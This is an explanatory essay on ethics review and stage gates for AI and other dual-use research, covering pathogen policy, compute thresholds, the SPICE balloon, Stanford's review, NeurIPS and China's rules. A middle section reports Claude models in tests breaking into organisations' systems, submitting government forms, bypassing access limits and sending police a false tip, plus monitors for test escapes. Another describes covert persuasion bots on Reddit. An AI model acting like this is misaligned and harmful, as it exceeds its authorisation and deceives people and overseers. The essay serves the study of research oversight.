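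The policy has two large gaps. It binds only researchers and institutions that receive federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. It also exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. An interagency group will monitor the overlap between AI and biology, but there is no outright ban on using AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

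Timing has been a problem too. The federal review body was due by 18 October 2026, while research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. The funding suspension that began in 2025 continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Until then, the review requirement is in effect a moratorium on borderline projects that a reviewer might approve.

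A topic list for AI would probably be harder to write. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey of language-technology researchers, the 48 respondents worked on 180 different tasks. They rated applications of language technology as the area most vulnerable to misuse, at 4.3 out of 5, and information retrieval as one of the least vulnerable, at 2.7. But the ratings and harms varied widely between tasks in the same area, so a list of areas would include many harmless projects and leave out some risky ones.

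### Computing power

A computing threshold leaves much less room for argument. Developers plan large training runs well in advance and know roughly how many arithmetic operations each will take, so they can usually tell before a run starts whether it will exceed the threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Developers can also argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose such a risk.

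California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law requires developers to ask a committee or the public for permission. Both use their thresholds to determine which developers must assess and disclose risks, but a legislature could also use such a threshold to trigger a review.

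The amount of computing power used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level each year. A capability that takes 9×10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵, the EU threshold, in two years and fewer soon afterwards. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained to write advertisements. A model can also gain abilities after training if someone gives it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

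The EU Act also exempts some research. It does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

The Act is less clear about a company that uses a powerful model only for its own work. Its preamble says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. SB 53 is more direct. It requires large developers to cover catastrophic risks from internal use in their published plans and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments.

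### Measured capabilities and intended use

Measured capability is in principle the best trigger for review, because reviewers want to know what a system can do. A rule might require review of any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, whatever its size or subject.

But developers have to build a system before anyone can test it, and by then most of the money has been spent. The result also depends on the testers' skill. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Passing is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one. Testing can itself be hazardous, since testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do without them.

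A trigger based on intended use can work much earlier, because a developer can state a system's purpose before writing any code. The EU AI Act uses this kind of trigger for many "high-risk" systems, such as those for sorting job applications. The approach suits products with one clear purpose but works badly for general-purpose models, whose developers do not know what most customers will do with them.

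It also misses misuse almost by definition. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of something that its makers developed without harmful intent, so an honest statement of intent would not reveal the risk. Researchers may not think about dual use much anyway. Of the survey respondents, 77% considered it at least somewhat important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. About a third said they took no steps to prevent it, which was the most common answer.

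### One small team and four triggers

In a hypothetical case, five biologists want an AI system to run their laboratory. They download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and modify, and fine-tune it on their own records. It will plan experiments, order DNA and control the robots that mix the samples. The biologists are looking for an enzyme that breaks down plastic, and they want the system to work overnight with no one present.

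The US topic list probably does not cover this work, because the enzyme is harmless and the fine-tuning is purely computational. If the system later proposed a change that could make a microbe more dangerous, a federally funded team would have to stop and report it. But someone would have to notice the proposal first, and nobody is there at three in the morning. A team with only private funding would have no such duty under the policy.

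The team's fine-tuning falls far below the computing thresholds. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and its original developer trained it on ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that training took 6×10²⁴ operations, which is already below both legal thresholds. Fine-tuning the model on 500 million tokens takes another 3×10²⁰ operations, 1/20,000 as many. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original computing power. To reach that level, the team would need nearly 7,000 times as much computing power as its fine-tuning uses.

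A capability test could reveal the danger if someone ran it on the finished system. The original developer tested the model without the team's records or robots, so those results are weak evidence of what the combined system can do. The five biologists may lack both the skill and the money to test whether their system could guide a stranger through work with a dangerous virus.

The team gives "better recycling" as the intended use. This is true and would get them through most reviews, but a reviewer could not learn from it what happens if the team publishes the fine-tuned model and someone else connects it to another laboratory.

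The most informative question in this case is what the system can do in the world without a person's approval, which none of the four triggers addresses directly. A form could ask whether the system can spend money, order materials, operate equipment or reach outside computers. This would also flag plenty of harmless systems, so the first check would have to be quick, perhaps an hour with a biosafety officer. A sensible scheme would probably use computing power to find the largest models early and a question about access to find small projects like this one. Capability tests are expensive, so reviewers could run them only on projects flagged by one of those two criteria.

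### Six possible gates

A trigger determines which projects are reviewed, but someone must also decide when to review them. The table lists six possible review gates for an AI system. Their order can vary, since a company may test a model on outside systems before its staff start using it.

| Gate | What reviewers know | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The purpose, the planned data and the budget, but almost nothing about behaviour | Everything, including whether to build the system |
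| Training run | The planned size and results from smaller models | The data, the size and the training goals, though stopping midway wastes money |
| Internal use | Early test results for the finished model | Who uses it, for which tasks and with what permissions |
| Testing with outside access | How it behaves in a closed environment | Which websites, accounts and machines it can reach |
| Release | Fuller test results and a record of internal use | Safeguards and customers, but nobody can recall published weights |
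| Major update | Complaints, accidents and patterns of real use | The new version, although customers may already depend on the old one |

This is Collingridge's dilemma, repeated at each stage. Reviewing at only one stage doesn't solve it, and a full review at all six would be too slow for most systems. But different stages suit different questions. The public can say at the proposal stage whether it wants an AI to run laboratories unattended, but experts can't judge a particular system's reliability until it exists.

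For frontier AI, the review before internal use is probably the most important. The company then has a finished model to test but does not yet depend on it for its own work. But it has already paid for the training and will press hard for approval, so it helps if reviewers have set the conditions for approval at an earlier review.

### The SPICE balloon

The best-documented example of a stage gate for a contested technology comes from geoengineering. Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British research project that began in 2010 with money from public research councils. Its scientists wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. Some studied which particles to use, others modelled the effects on the climate, and engineers studied whether a balloon could hold up a pipe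 about 20 kilometres long to deliver the particles.

The engineers planned an outdoor test at one-twentieth of that scale. A balloon would lift a hose one kilometre above a deserted field, and the hose would spray about 150 litres of water, roughly two bathtubs full. They would measure how the balloon and its tether moved and use the results to improve their computer models. The test would release no reflective particles and could not affect the climate.

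The project had already passed ethical review, which found negligible risk, according to Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*. But the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), held back the money for the balloon test until the project cleared a stage gate. A panel consisting of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from a civil society group assessed it in 2011 against five criteria:

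| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| It complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending further work |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and can review them as new information emerges | Passed, pending further work |
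| The team has ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups think of those uses | Passed, pending further work |

The first two are what an ordinary committee would check. The other three concern what the test might lead to. The panel wanted more work on these, so it recommended a delay to let the team consult interested groups. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, wrote in *Testbed delay* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the scientists and engineers supported the delay and that he looked forward to the conversations.

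Opposition to the test had meanwhile grown. More than fifty organisations signed a petition against it, partly because they feared that politicians would use geoengineering as an excuse not to cut emissions. Some specialists disliked the test too. David Keith, a prominent geoengineering researcher, said he had never understood the point of it, since it would only help make an already cheap method cheaper. He thought the serious problems were the environmental risks and who would control the technology.

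On 16 May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Watson gave his reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). There were no international agreements on geoengineering, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. A year into the project, the team had also learned of a patent application on the delivery technology, filed before SPICE began. All the partners had agreed not to profit from the results, so the application looked like a serious conflict of interest. Finally, sorting out these issues would take time, and the measurements would be less useful to the computer models as the project neared its end, so a further delay would in practice have meant cancelling the test anyway.

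Hugh Hunt, the engineer responsible for the balloon, gave a less reflective account. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, he says that EPSRC had expressly told the team not to spend the money until it gave the go-ahead, and that they had "had enough of waiting". Experts quoted by the Science Media Centre also say the project never passed the gate. The two accounts are compatible. The panel never rejected the test, but the gate delayed it until the researchers had found their own reasons, some of them good, to give up.

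The gate succeeded in raising the argument about patents and future use before the technology gained more momentum. Reviewers who looked only at safety would have let the balloon fly. The gate worked because EPSRC controlled the funding, and nobody has that leverage over an AI company spending its own money. The gate did not establish what the wider public wanted. In workshops held alongside the project, almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, although very few were comfortable with the technology it might serve. Much of what is known about the process also comes from people who took part in it, including Macnaghten, so published accounts may be more favourable than the engineers' own view.

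SPICE shows a problem with exempting small experiments from review. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, describes several proposals for such exemptions. Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson suggested banning experiments above a certain size and allowing those below a second, lower limit. Another researcher, Alan Robock, would have applied extra scrutiny only to outdoor work. The balloon was small enough to be exempt under any size limit, yet it caused more controversy than the computer studies that had done much to make geoengineering seem feasible. Stilgoe asks whether even those studies should be free of public oversight. The same question applies to the US policy on pathogens, which largely exempts work done on computers.

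Harvard's SCoPEx project ended in a similar way. Keith and colleagues proposed to release a small amount of material in the stratosphere and study its effects, including on ozone. They calculated that this would affect the climate less than a single airliner flight. In 2021, the team planned to test the balloon and its equipment in northern Sweden without releasing anything. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the project's independent advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

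In both cases, review prevented a physically harmless test mainly by delaying it. The reviewers may have been right to do so, but neither case shows that reviewers at a stage gate can address the objections to a contested project and then approve it.

### When a test is already operation

With AI, it can be harder than it was with SPICE to tell when research ends and operation, meaning use in the world, begins. People argued about SPICE, but everyone could tell whether the balloon was in the air. An engineer can test a pipe at one-twentieth scale with water, but the final tests of an AI model use the model itself, with all its abilities. If the model has an internet connection, a test may differ from real use only in what the testers intend.

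Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which its Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By September, the company had found a fourth case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the test environment wrongly. As is normal in tests of this kind, the models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that released products have. The most hazardous version of a model was therefore in contact with the outside world before a release review could have examined it.

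Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October, covers milder cases. Models had submitted forms on real websites, exploited software flaws and got around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Another sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. In one case outside testing, a model that a company researcher was using for ordinary internal work obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee.

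Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company judged the real-world impact of the October cases to be minimal. The police tip ended up in a spam folder, and nobody at the company noticed it for more than two months. That delay weakens the otherwise reasonable conclusion that Anthropic needed better engineering rather than ethics review. A reviewer who had approved these tests as laboratory research would have been wrong about where they were taking place and would not have found out in time to stop them.

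The EU's research exemption does not fit well when a test meant to be simulated reaches real systems. It covers testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions", a phrase that suggests a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. Anthropic's cybersecurity testers thought they were running a simulation, but the models entered the systems of real organisations. A lawyer could argue that the exemption still applied because the testers did not intend a real-world trial, although those organisations might disagree.

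A better rule would depend on what a system can reach, whatever the developer calls the activity. Before a model first gets access to live websites, other people's accounts or physical equipment, someone outside the project team would check the connection, the limits on the model's actions and the means of stopping it. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that it moved some tests to offline versions and stopped running others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes software that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

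These precautions make tests less realistic, because a model may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one. Developers who want to know how a system behaves in the world will eventually have to let it act there, and a gate should make them do so deliberately and in small steps. The five biologists could first run their system in a simulated laboratory, then let it control the robots while someone watches. They could keep human approval for every DNA order until they have months of results, and they could still disconnect the system at any step if something goes wrong.

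## Ethics review of AI research at universities and conferences

At a US university, the institutional review board is the obvious body to run a stage gate, but most AI research never goes before such a board. Stanford University and NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, have each tried to provide the missing review. Stanford reviews projects before the researchers receive their funding, and NeurIPS reviews them after the work is finished.

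### Why most AI research never reaches a review board

US review boards work under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so it usually doesn't cover research that a company funds itself. The research must also involve a "human subject". The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines this as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with that person or by using private information that identifies them.

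Many AI projects fall outside this definition because they study software. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that boards such as Stanford's do not count a project as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. The rule also exempts projects that use data identifying people if the data are publicly available, as is much of the data that developers collect from the web.

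Suppose a university group trains a model on two million public posts to write political messages tailored to each reader. No board has to review the project. The group then pays 60 volunteers to read the messages and records how many change their minds. Because the study now has human subjects, a board checks that the volunteers understand what they are agreeing to and that their answers stay confidential, and it can refuse the study on those grounds. But under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board should not consider the research's long-range effects, such as the chance that a campaign will later send such messages to 60 million voters.

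The limit on considering long-range effects has some justification. The regulation gives influence on public policy as an example of such an effect. A board free to weigh it could block a study of rent control because its members disliked the policy the results might support. A board may also have as few as five members, who would probably be poor at forecasting elections.

HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* notes that the regulations mostly do not address harm to people who are not research subjects, but that review boards commonly consider it anyway. This includes harm from the research itself, such as distress to a volunteer's family, but not harm from what other people later do with the results.

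Researchers who use public data often seem to work without an ethics board. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis of studies that used Reddit data, only 13.9% of which mentioned a review board or anything similar. Some of the others may have had approval without reporting it. Access to a board does not necessarily help prevent misuse. In a survey of language-technology researchers by Kaffee and colleagues, most had access to an ethics board, but only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse of their work.

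### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford began requiring applicants for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) to go through an Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which considers a project's risks to society.

Each research team submits a statement of at least a page with its grant application. The team describes the project's main risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. It then lists principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and explains which specific design decisions will apply them in the project. The organisers added the requirement for principles and design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

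The institute reviews the applications for scientific merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of Stanford faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Each panellist has to decide how to score a harm whose probability nobody knows. The researchers see the comments but not the scores.

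The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects at once and asks the other teams to respond. The chairs pass each response to the panellists and continue the exchange, by email or in a meeting, until the team has a reasonable plan for reducing the risks. The institute releases no money until this process ends. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

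A proposal for AI tutoring systems shows what the panel can achieve. The panellists asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, whose data would train them, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups of students, and work with specialists in educational equity. The first commitment is a design constraint that someone could later check.

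The panel accepted less in other cases. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. After two rounds of feedback, the team promised that every paper from the project would explain the design's privacy features and why they matter. The panel considered this commitment, together with its discussions with the team, appropriate to the level of risk, although an employer who wants to monitor staff could ignore what the papers say.

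In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues in the seed proposals:

| Issue | Proposals in which researchers raised it | Proposals in which panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| People missing from the data or the intended users | 18 | 6 |
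| Matters for an ordinary review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected groups in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The second column of figures is the study's best evidence because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the process. In 26 of the 35 proposals, panellists raised at least one issue that the researchers had missed. Outside readers evidently notice issues that a team overlooks or prefers not to mention in its own work.

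Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects also answered a survey. Of these respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whom the panel had cleared at once would do so only if the funder required it. Interviews with researchers from 15 projects suggest a smaller effect, at least at that early stage. Four interviewees could name a concrete change they had made, and one of these changes was to make privacy the main question of the research. Another interviewee had already collected the data by the time the panel commented on how to collect it.

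These answers cannot show that the review prevented any harm. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen this grant programme because it included an ethics review. Twelve project leaders did not respond. Those who did had just received money from the programme and might want more, so they had little reason to complain. "Influenced the design" could mean anything from one new sentence to a different research question. 73% thought that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which gives researchers a reason to like the review even if it does not protect the people their projects might affect. A better study would compare reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones several years later.

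In Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), the scholars who run the review draw on five years of experience with it as a condition of the institute's grants. Stanford HAI also describes administrative problems and changes to the process since 2020. The Stanford Daily reports that other researchers have asked the panel for advice on their projects, and that its organisers have begun to extend it to other areas of engineering and technology.

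A national funder could apply the same method much more widely. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that the CHIPS and Science Act directs the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of research, to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges grant applications. Stanford's response was part of the consultation on how to do this.

### NeurIPS and review at publication

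AI companies also submit papers to conferences, so conferences can ask them questions that university funders cannot. In 2020, NeurIPS told all authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering ethical aspects and good and bad consequences for society. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that this did not apply.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe how the organisers enforced the broader impact requirement. Referees could not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but they could flag ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of the thirteen papers sent to the advisers, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic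 data.

Several referees complained on social media about the quality of the statements. The poor quality is not surprising, since most authors were technical researchers with little training or guidance on the question. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which EPSRC, the main funder of SPICE, asked nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their work. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt unqualified to answer. The applicants who thought more broadly had brought specialists from other fields into their projects.

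The EPSRC applicants wrote before their projects began, so asking early is not enough. Stanford's panel may have had more success mainly because other people read the statements and replied.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which was still part of the submission process in 2025. Authors say whether their paper discusses possible harm to society, and may answer no if they give a reason. This is less work for everyone, but an author can truthfully answer yes if the paper has a single sentence on the subject. Kaffee and colleagues have proposed a short set of questions on malicious reuse that conferences could add to such checklists.

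Unlike a funder's panel, reviewers at publication can examine what the researchers built, but they can do little about harm that has already happened. In 2015, a conference on computer networks received a paper on internet censorship whose researchers had collected data through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the organisers published it with a note about the ethical controversy. The journal *PNAS* added an expression of concern to a study of how emotions spread through social networks only after researchers protested, and in both cases it was too late to ask the people involved for permission.

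Rejecting a paper is also a weak penalty. The authors lose some prestige, but they can put the same paper online that afternoon. A funder, by contrast, can prevent the work by withholding money, or at least make the researchers look for money elsewhere. For research that is dangerous once published, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards, a conference's decision may therefore come too late even if the advisers judge the paper correctly. A conference also cannot control research that a company does not publish, which includes much of the work on the most capable models.

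### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In principle, the University of Zurich's committee had a much easier case than Stanford's panel or the NeurIPS advisers. The researchers wanted to test whether AI could change people's minds in a real online debate. The study harmed identifiable people while it was running, which is the kind of harm research ethics committees were created to prevent. The committee saw the plan in advance and spotted the main problems, but the experiment went ahead.

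The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher at the university submitted the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. The application covered four studies, and only this one used AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". According to the university's later account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

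Following the third recommendation would have ended the study in its planned form, because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and the researchers believed disclosure would make the experiment unworkable. The moderators say they would have refused permission. The committee had in effect advised against the experiment, but it phrased this advice as a condition, which nobody enforced.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran more than 30 accounts on the forum and posted over 1,500 AI-written comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Far Did They Go?* that the system generated 16 possible replies to each post, and a language model picked the one to use. Some replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from that person's earlier posts. In one instruction, published by 404 Media, the researchers told this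 second model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics. The users had not been asked for consent and did not know about the study.

The bots posed as invented people, including a survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed examined the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. They found that 43% adopted some identity and 46% referred to the identity of the reader or of another group. The researchers who ran the bots say they checked every comment by hand before posting it.

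The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In their announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) report that the researchers presented the study as approved and quoted an approval number. During the experiment, however, the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values, which the committee had considered, to personalised ones without consulting the committee. They had also relied on a provision for group applications, which lets a committee consider several studies before they are fully defined.

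In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologise for breaking the forum's rules but argue that the subject was important enough to justify it. They had a point about its importance, since their draft results suggested that AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing opinions on the forum. People running covert propaganda campaigns could exploit this if they learned it first. But the researchers could have studied the question in other ways. Jaidka and Ahmed cite an earlier randomised trial in which participants debated with a personalised AI model, and the moderators point out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members.

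Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) what she would have checked as a committee member. Researchers may sometimes do without consent, but only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. For this study, she would also have required the moderators' permission, as a study in a school would need the school's. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist, which in her view probably meant the study was no longer low-risk. A committee can make up for failing to foresee such a risk if researchers have to return to it before they change their plans. The US Common Rule requires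 this, except when a change is needed at once to protect participants.

The Zurich advice did not bind anyone, for several reasons. The faculty committee's assessments are only recommendations, and the university holds researchers responsible for carrying out and publishing their projects. The university also says that the lead researcher started the experiment after leaving in September 2024, and that nobody working on it was at the university by then. The study also needed nothing that the committee controlled, since anyone with a few Reddit accounts and access to commercial AI models could have run it. Reddit did more than the committee to interrupt the study. Without knowing about the research, it had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms before the moderators' announcement.

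Afterwards, the committee told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that it had no legal power to stop publication. It also thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers then decided not to publish, apparently because of the public reaction. The committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities.

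### Signs of a working review

Outsiders can rarely read a committee's files, and the statement "approved by an ethics committee" did not help the members of r/changemyview. It helps more to know what the researchers could not have done without the committee's agreement. The Stanford researchers could not have received their grant, whereas the Zurich researchers lost nothing by ignoring the committee's advice. An AI company might similarly require agreement before a project gets computing time or permission to connect a model to the internet, provided that the reviewers, and not the project's manager, control these.

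The number of refusals is a less reliable sign of a review's effect than the changes teams make to their proposals. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, which could mean that it was too lenient, or that it improved the doubtful projects until they were acceptable. One engineer told interviewers that the team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel, and a count of refusals would not include that. An outsider can look for changes by asking to compare a few proposals before and after review. The review has had some effect if a team has dropped a dataset, added a safeguard or changed what it is building, but it is probably a formality if only the wording of the risk section has changed.

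Reviewers of AI projects should also see the actual instructions to the model, a sample of its outputs and a list of what the system can access. A committee that reads only a two-page summary of a persuasion experiment will not learn that the instructions contain a false statement about consent. Reviewers should see this material again when the plan changes, because an AI experiment can change a great deal in an afternoon. Stanford's panel planned to look at each project again every year, as part of its report to the funder. That is better than a single approval, but an experiment as short as the Reddit one, which took about four months, could end before its first annual review.

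Finally, an outsider can look at who sits on the committee and whether it publishes its results. US boards must include at least one member from outside the institution and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from the decision. Stanford's panel consisted of the university's own faculty, and its organisers acknowledge that the lack of community representatives is an obvious limitation. They published their figures, including the unflattering ones, as did the NeurIPS organisers in 2020. If a committee will not say how many projects it has reviewed, or how many it has changed, outsiders have to take its work on trust.

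## Ethics review required by law and review inside AI companies

Stanford's institute can withhold a grant, but this does not restrain a company that spends its own money. A government can require such a company to obtain approval, as China has begun to do for AI. Some companies have set up their own reviews, but these last only as long as the company wants them.

### China's rules, step by step

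In 2023, ten Chinese government bodies, academies and associations adopted general rules on ethics review, which took effect that December. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). In 2026, ten departments added measures specifically for AI. The text is dated 20 March, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Both sets of rules are in force, although they are labelled "trial". The AI measures leave many details to the 2023 rules, so a developer has to read both.

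The AI measures cover research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They can apply to projects that have no human subjects or are privately funded. Most AI research in the United States goes unreviewed for one of those two reasons.

**Who must have a committee.** China's AI measures refer to an article of the 2023 rules that requires an organisation to set up an ethics committee only if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, a term that neither text defines. An organisation without a committee, or with one that can't do the review adequately, must commission a review from an outside service centre, as must people who don't work for an organisation. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial English translation,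 overstates the duty in its commentary, saying that every university, research institution and company developing AI must set up a committee.

A committee has at least seven members, who serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. They must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people from other organisations.

To apply for ethics review in China, the project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the ethical rules. The plan must describe the funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, intended product and expected users. The risk assessment must cover the risks of the technology's expected use and explain how the team will monitor them and respond to an emergency. A Chinese committee therefore has to consider some of the long-range effects that an American review board should not consider.

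At least five members must attend a committee meeting, and together they must represent the required kinds of expertise. Under the 2023 rules, a decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of those present, so at a meeting of five, four must agree. The committee can invite outside advisers, but they do not vote.

The members judge the project on six criteria. The grid agent, the hypothetical AI system that would run a region's electricity supply, illustrates how each might apply.

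| Criterion | What the committee asks | A question about the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Does the project have scientific and social value, and do the benefits justify the risks? | Are fewer blackouts worth depending on the agent? |
| Fairness | Are the data and design reasonable, and do they guard against discrimination? | Will poorer districts lose power more often? |
| Control and reliability | Does the system cope with extreme conditions, and can its users intervene? | Can an engineer overrule it during an ice storm? |
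| Transparency | Does the developer disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks? | Can residents find out why their street went dark? |
| Traceable responsibility | Do logs record each stage, and are the staff qualified? | Could investigators reconstruct a bad decision? |
| Privacy | Does the project protect personal data? | Who sees each household's electricity use? |

These questions cover much more than consent forms, but the measures set no standard for an adequate answer. Two committees could both follow the rules and still disagree about whether the risks in the same file are reasonable.

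More specific guidance has begun to appear. 中国宁波网's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) describes robot research guidelines that the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 30 November. Under the guidelines, developers of highly autonomous robots should specify which decisions the machine can make alone and when a human must confirm them. Developers of companion robots should not optimise them for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. A committee can check a design against rules like these much more easily than against a principle like "human well-being".

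The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to decide, or longer in complex cases if it sets a new deadline. It can approve the project, refuse it, or require 修改后再审, "review again after modification". This phrase appears in the official Chinese text, reprinted in full in *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The industry ministry (工信部) also uses it in its explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). Geopolitechs' unofficial translation mistakenly gives this option as "approval after modification".

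The mistranslation would allow a team to make the changes and start work, but the official text requires it to return to the committee, which may still refuse. The translation also omits 等, roughly "and so on", from the end of the Chinese list. The 2023 rules include approval with modifications as a separate option, so committees may still be able to use it for small corrections.

An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days. Only the applicant can appeal, so a resident who would have to live with the grid agent cannot challenge an approval.

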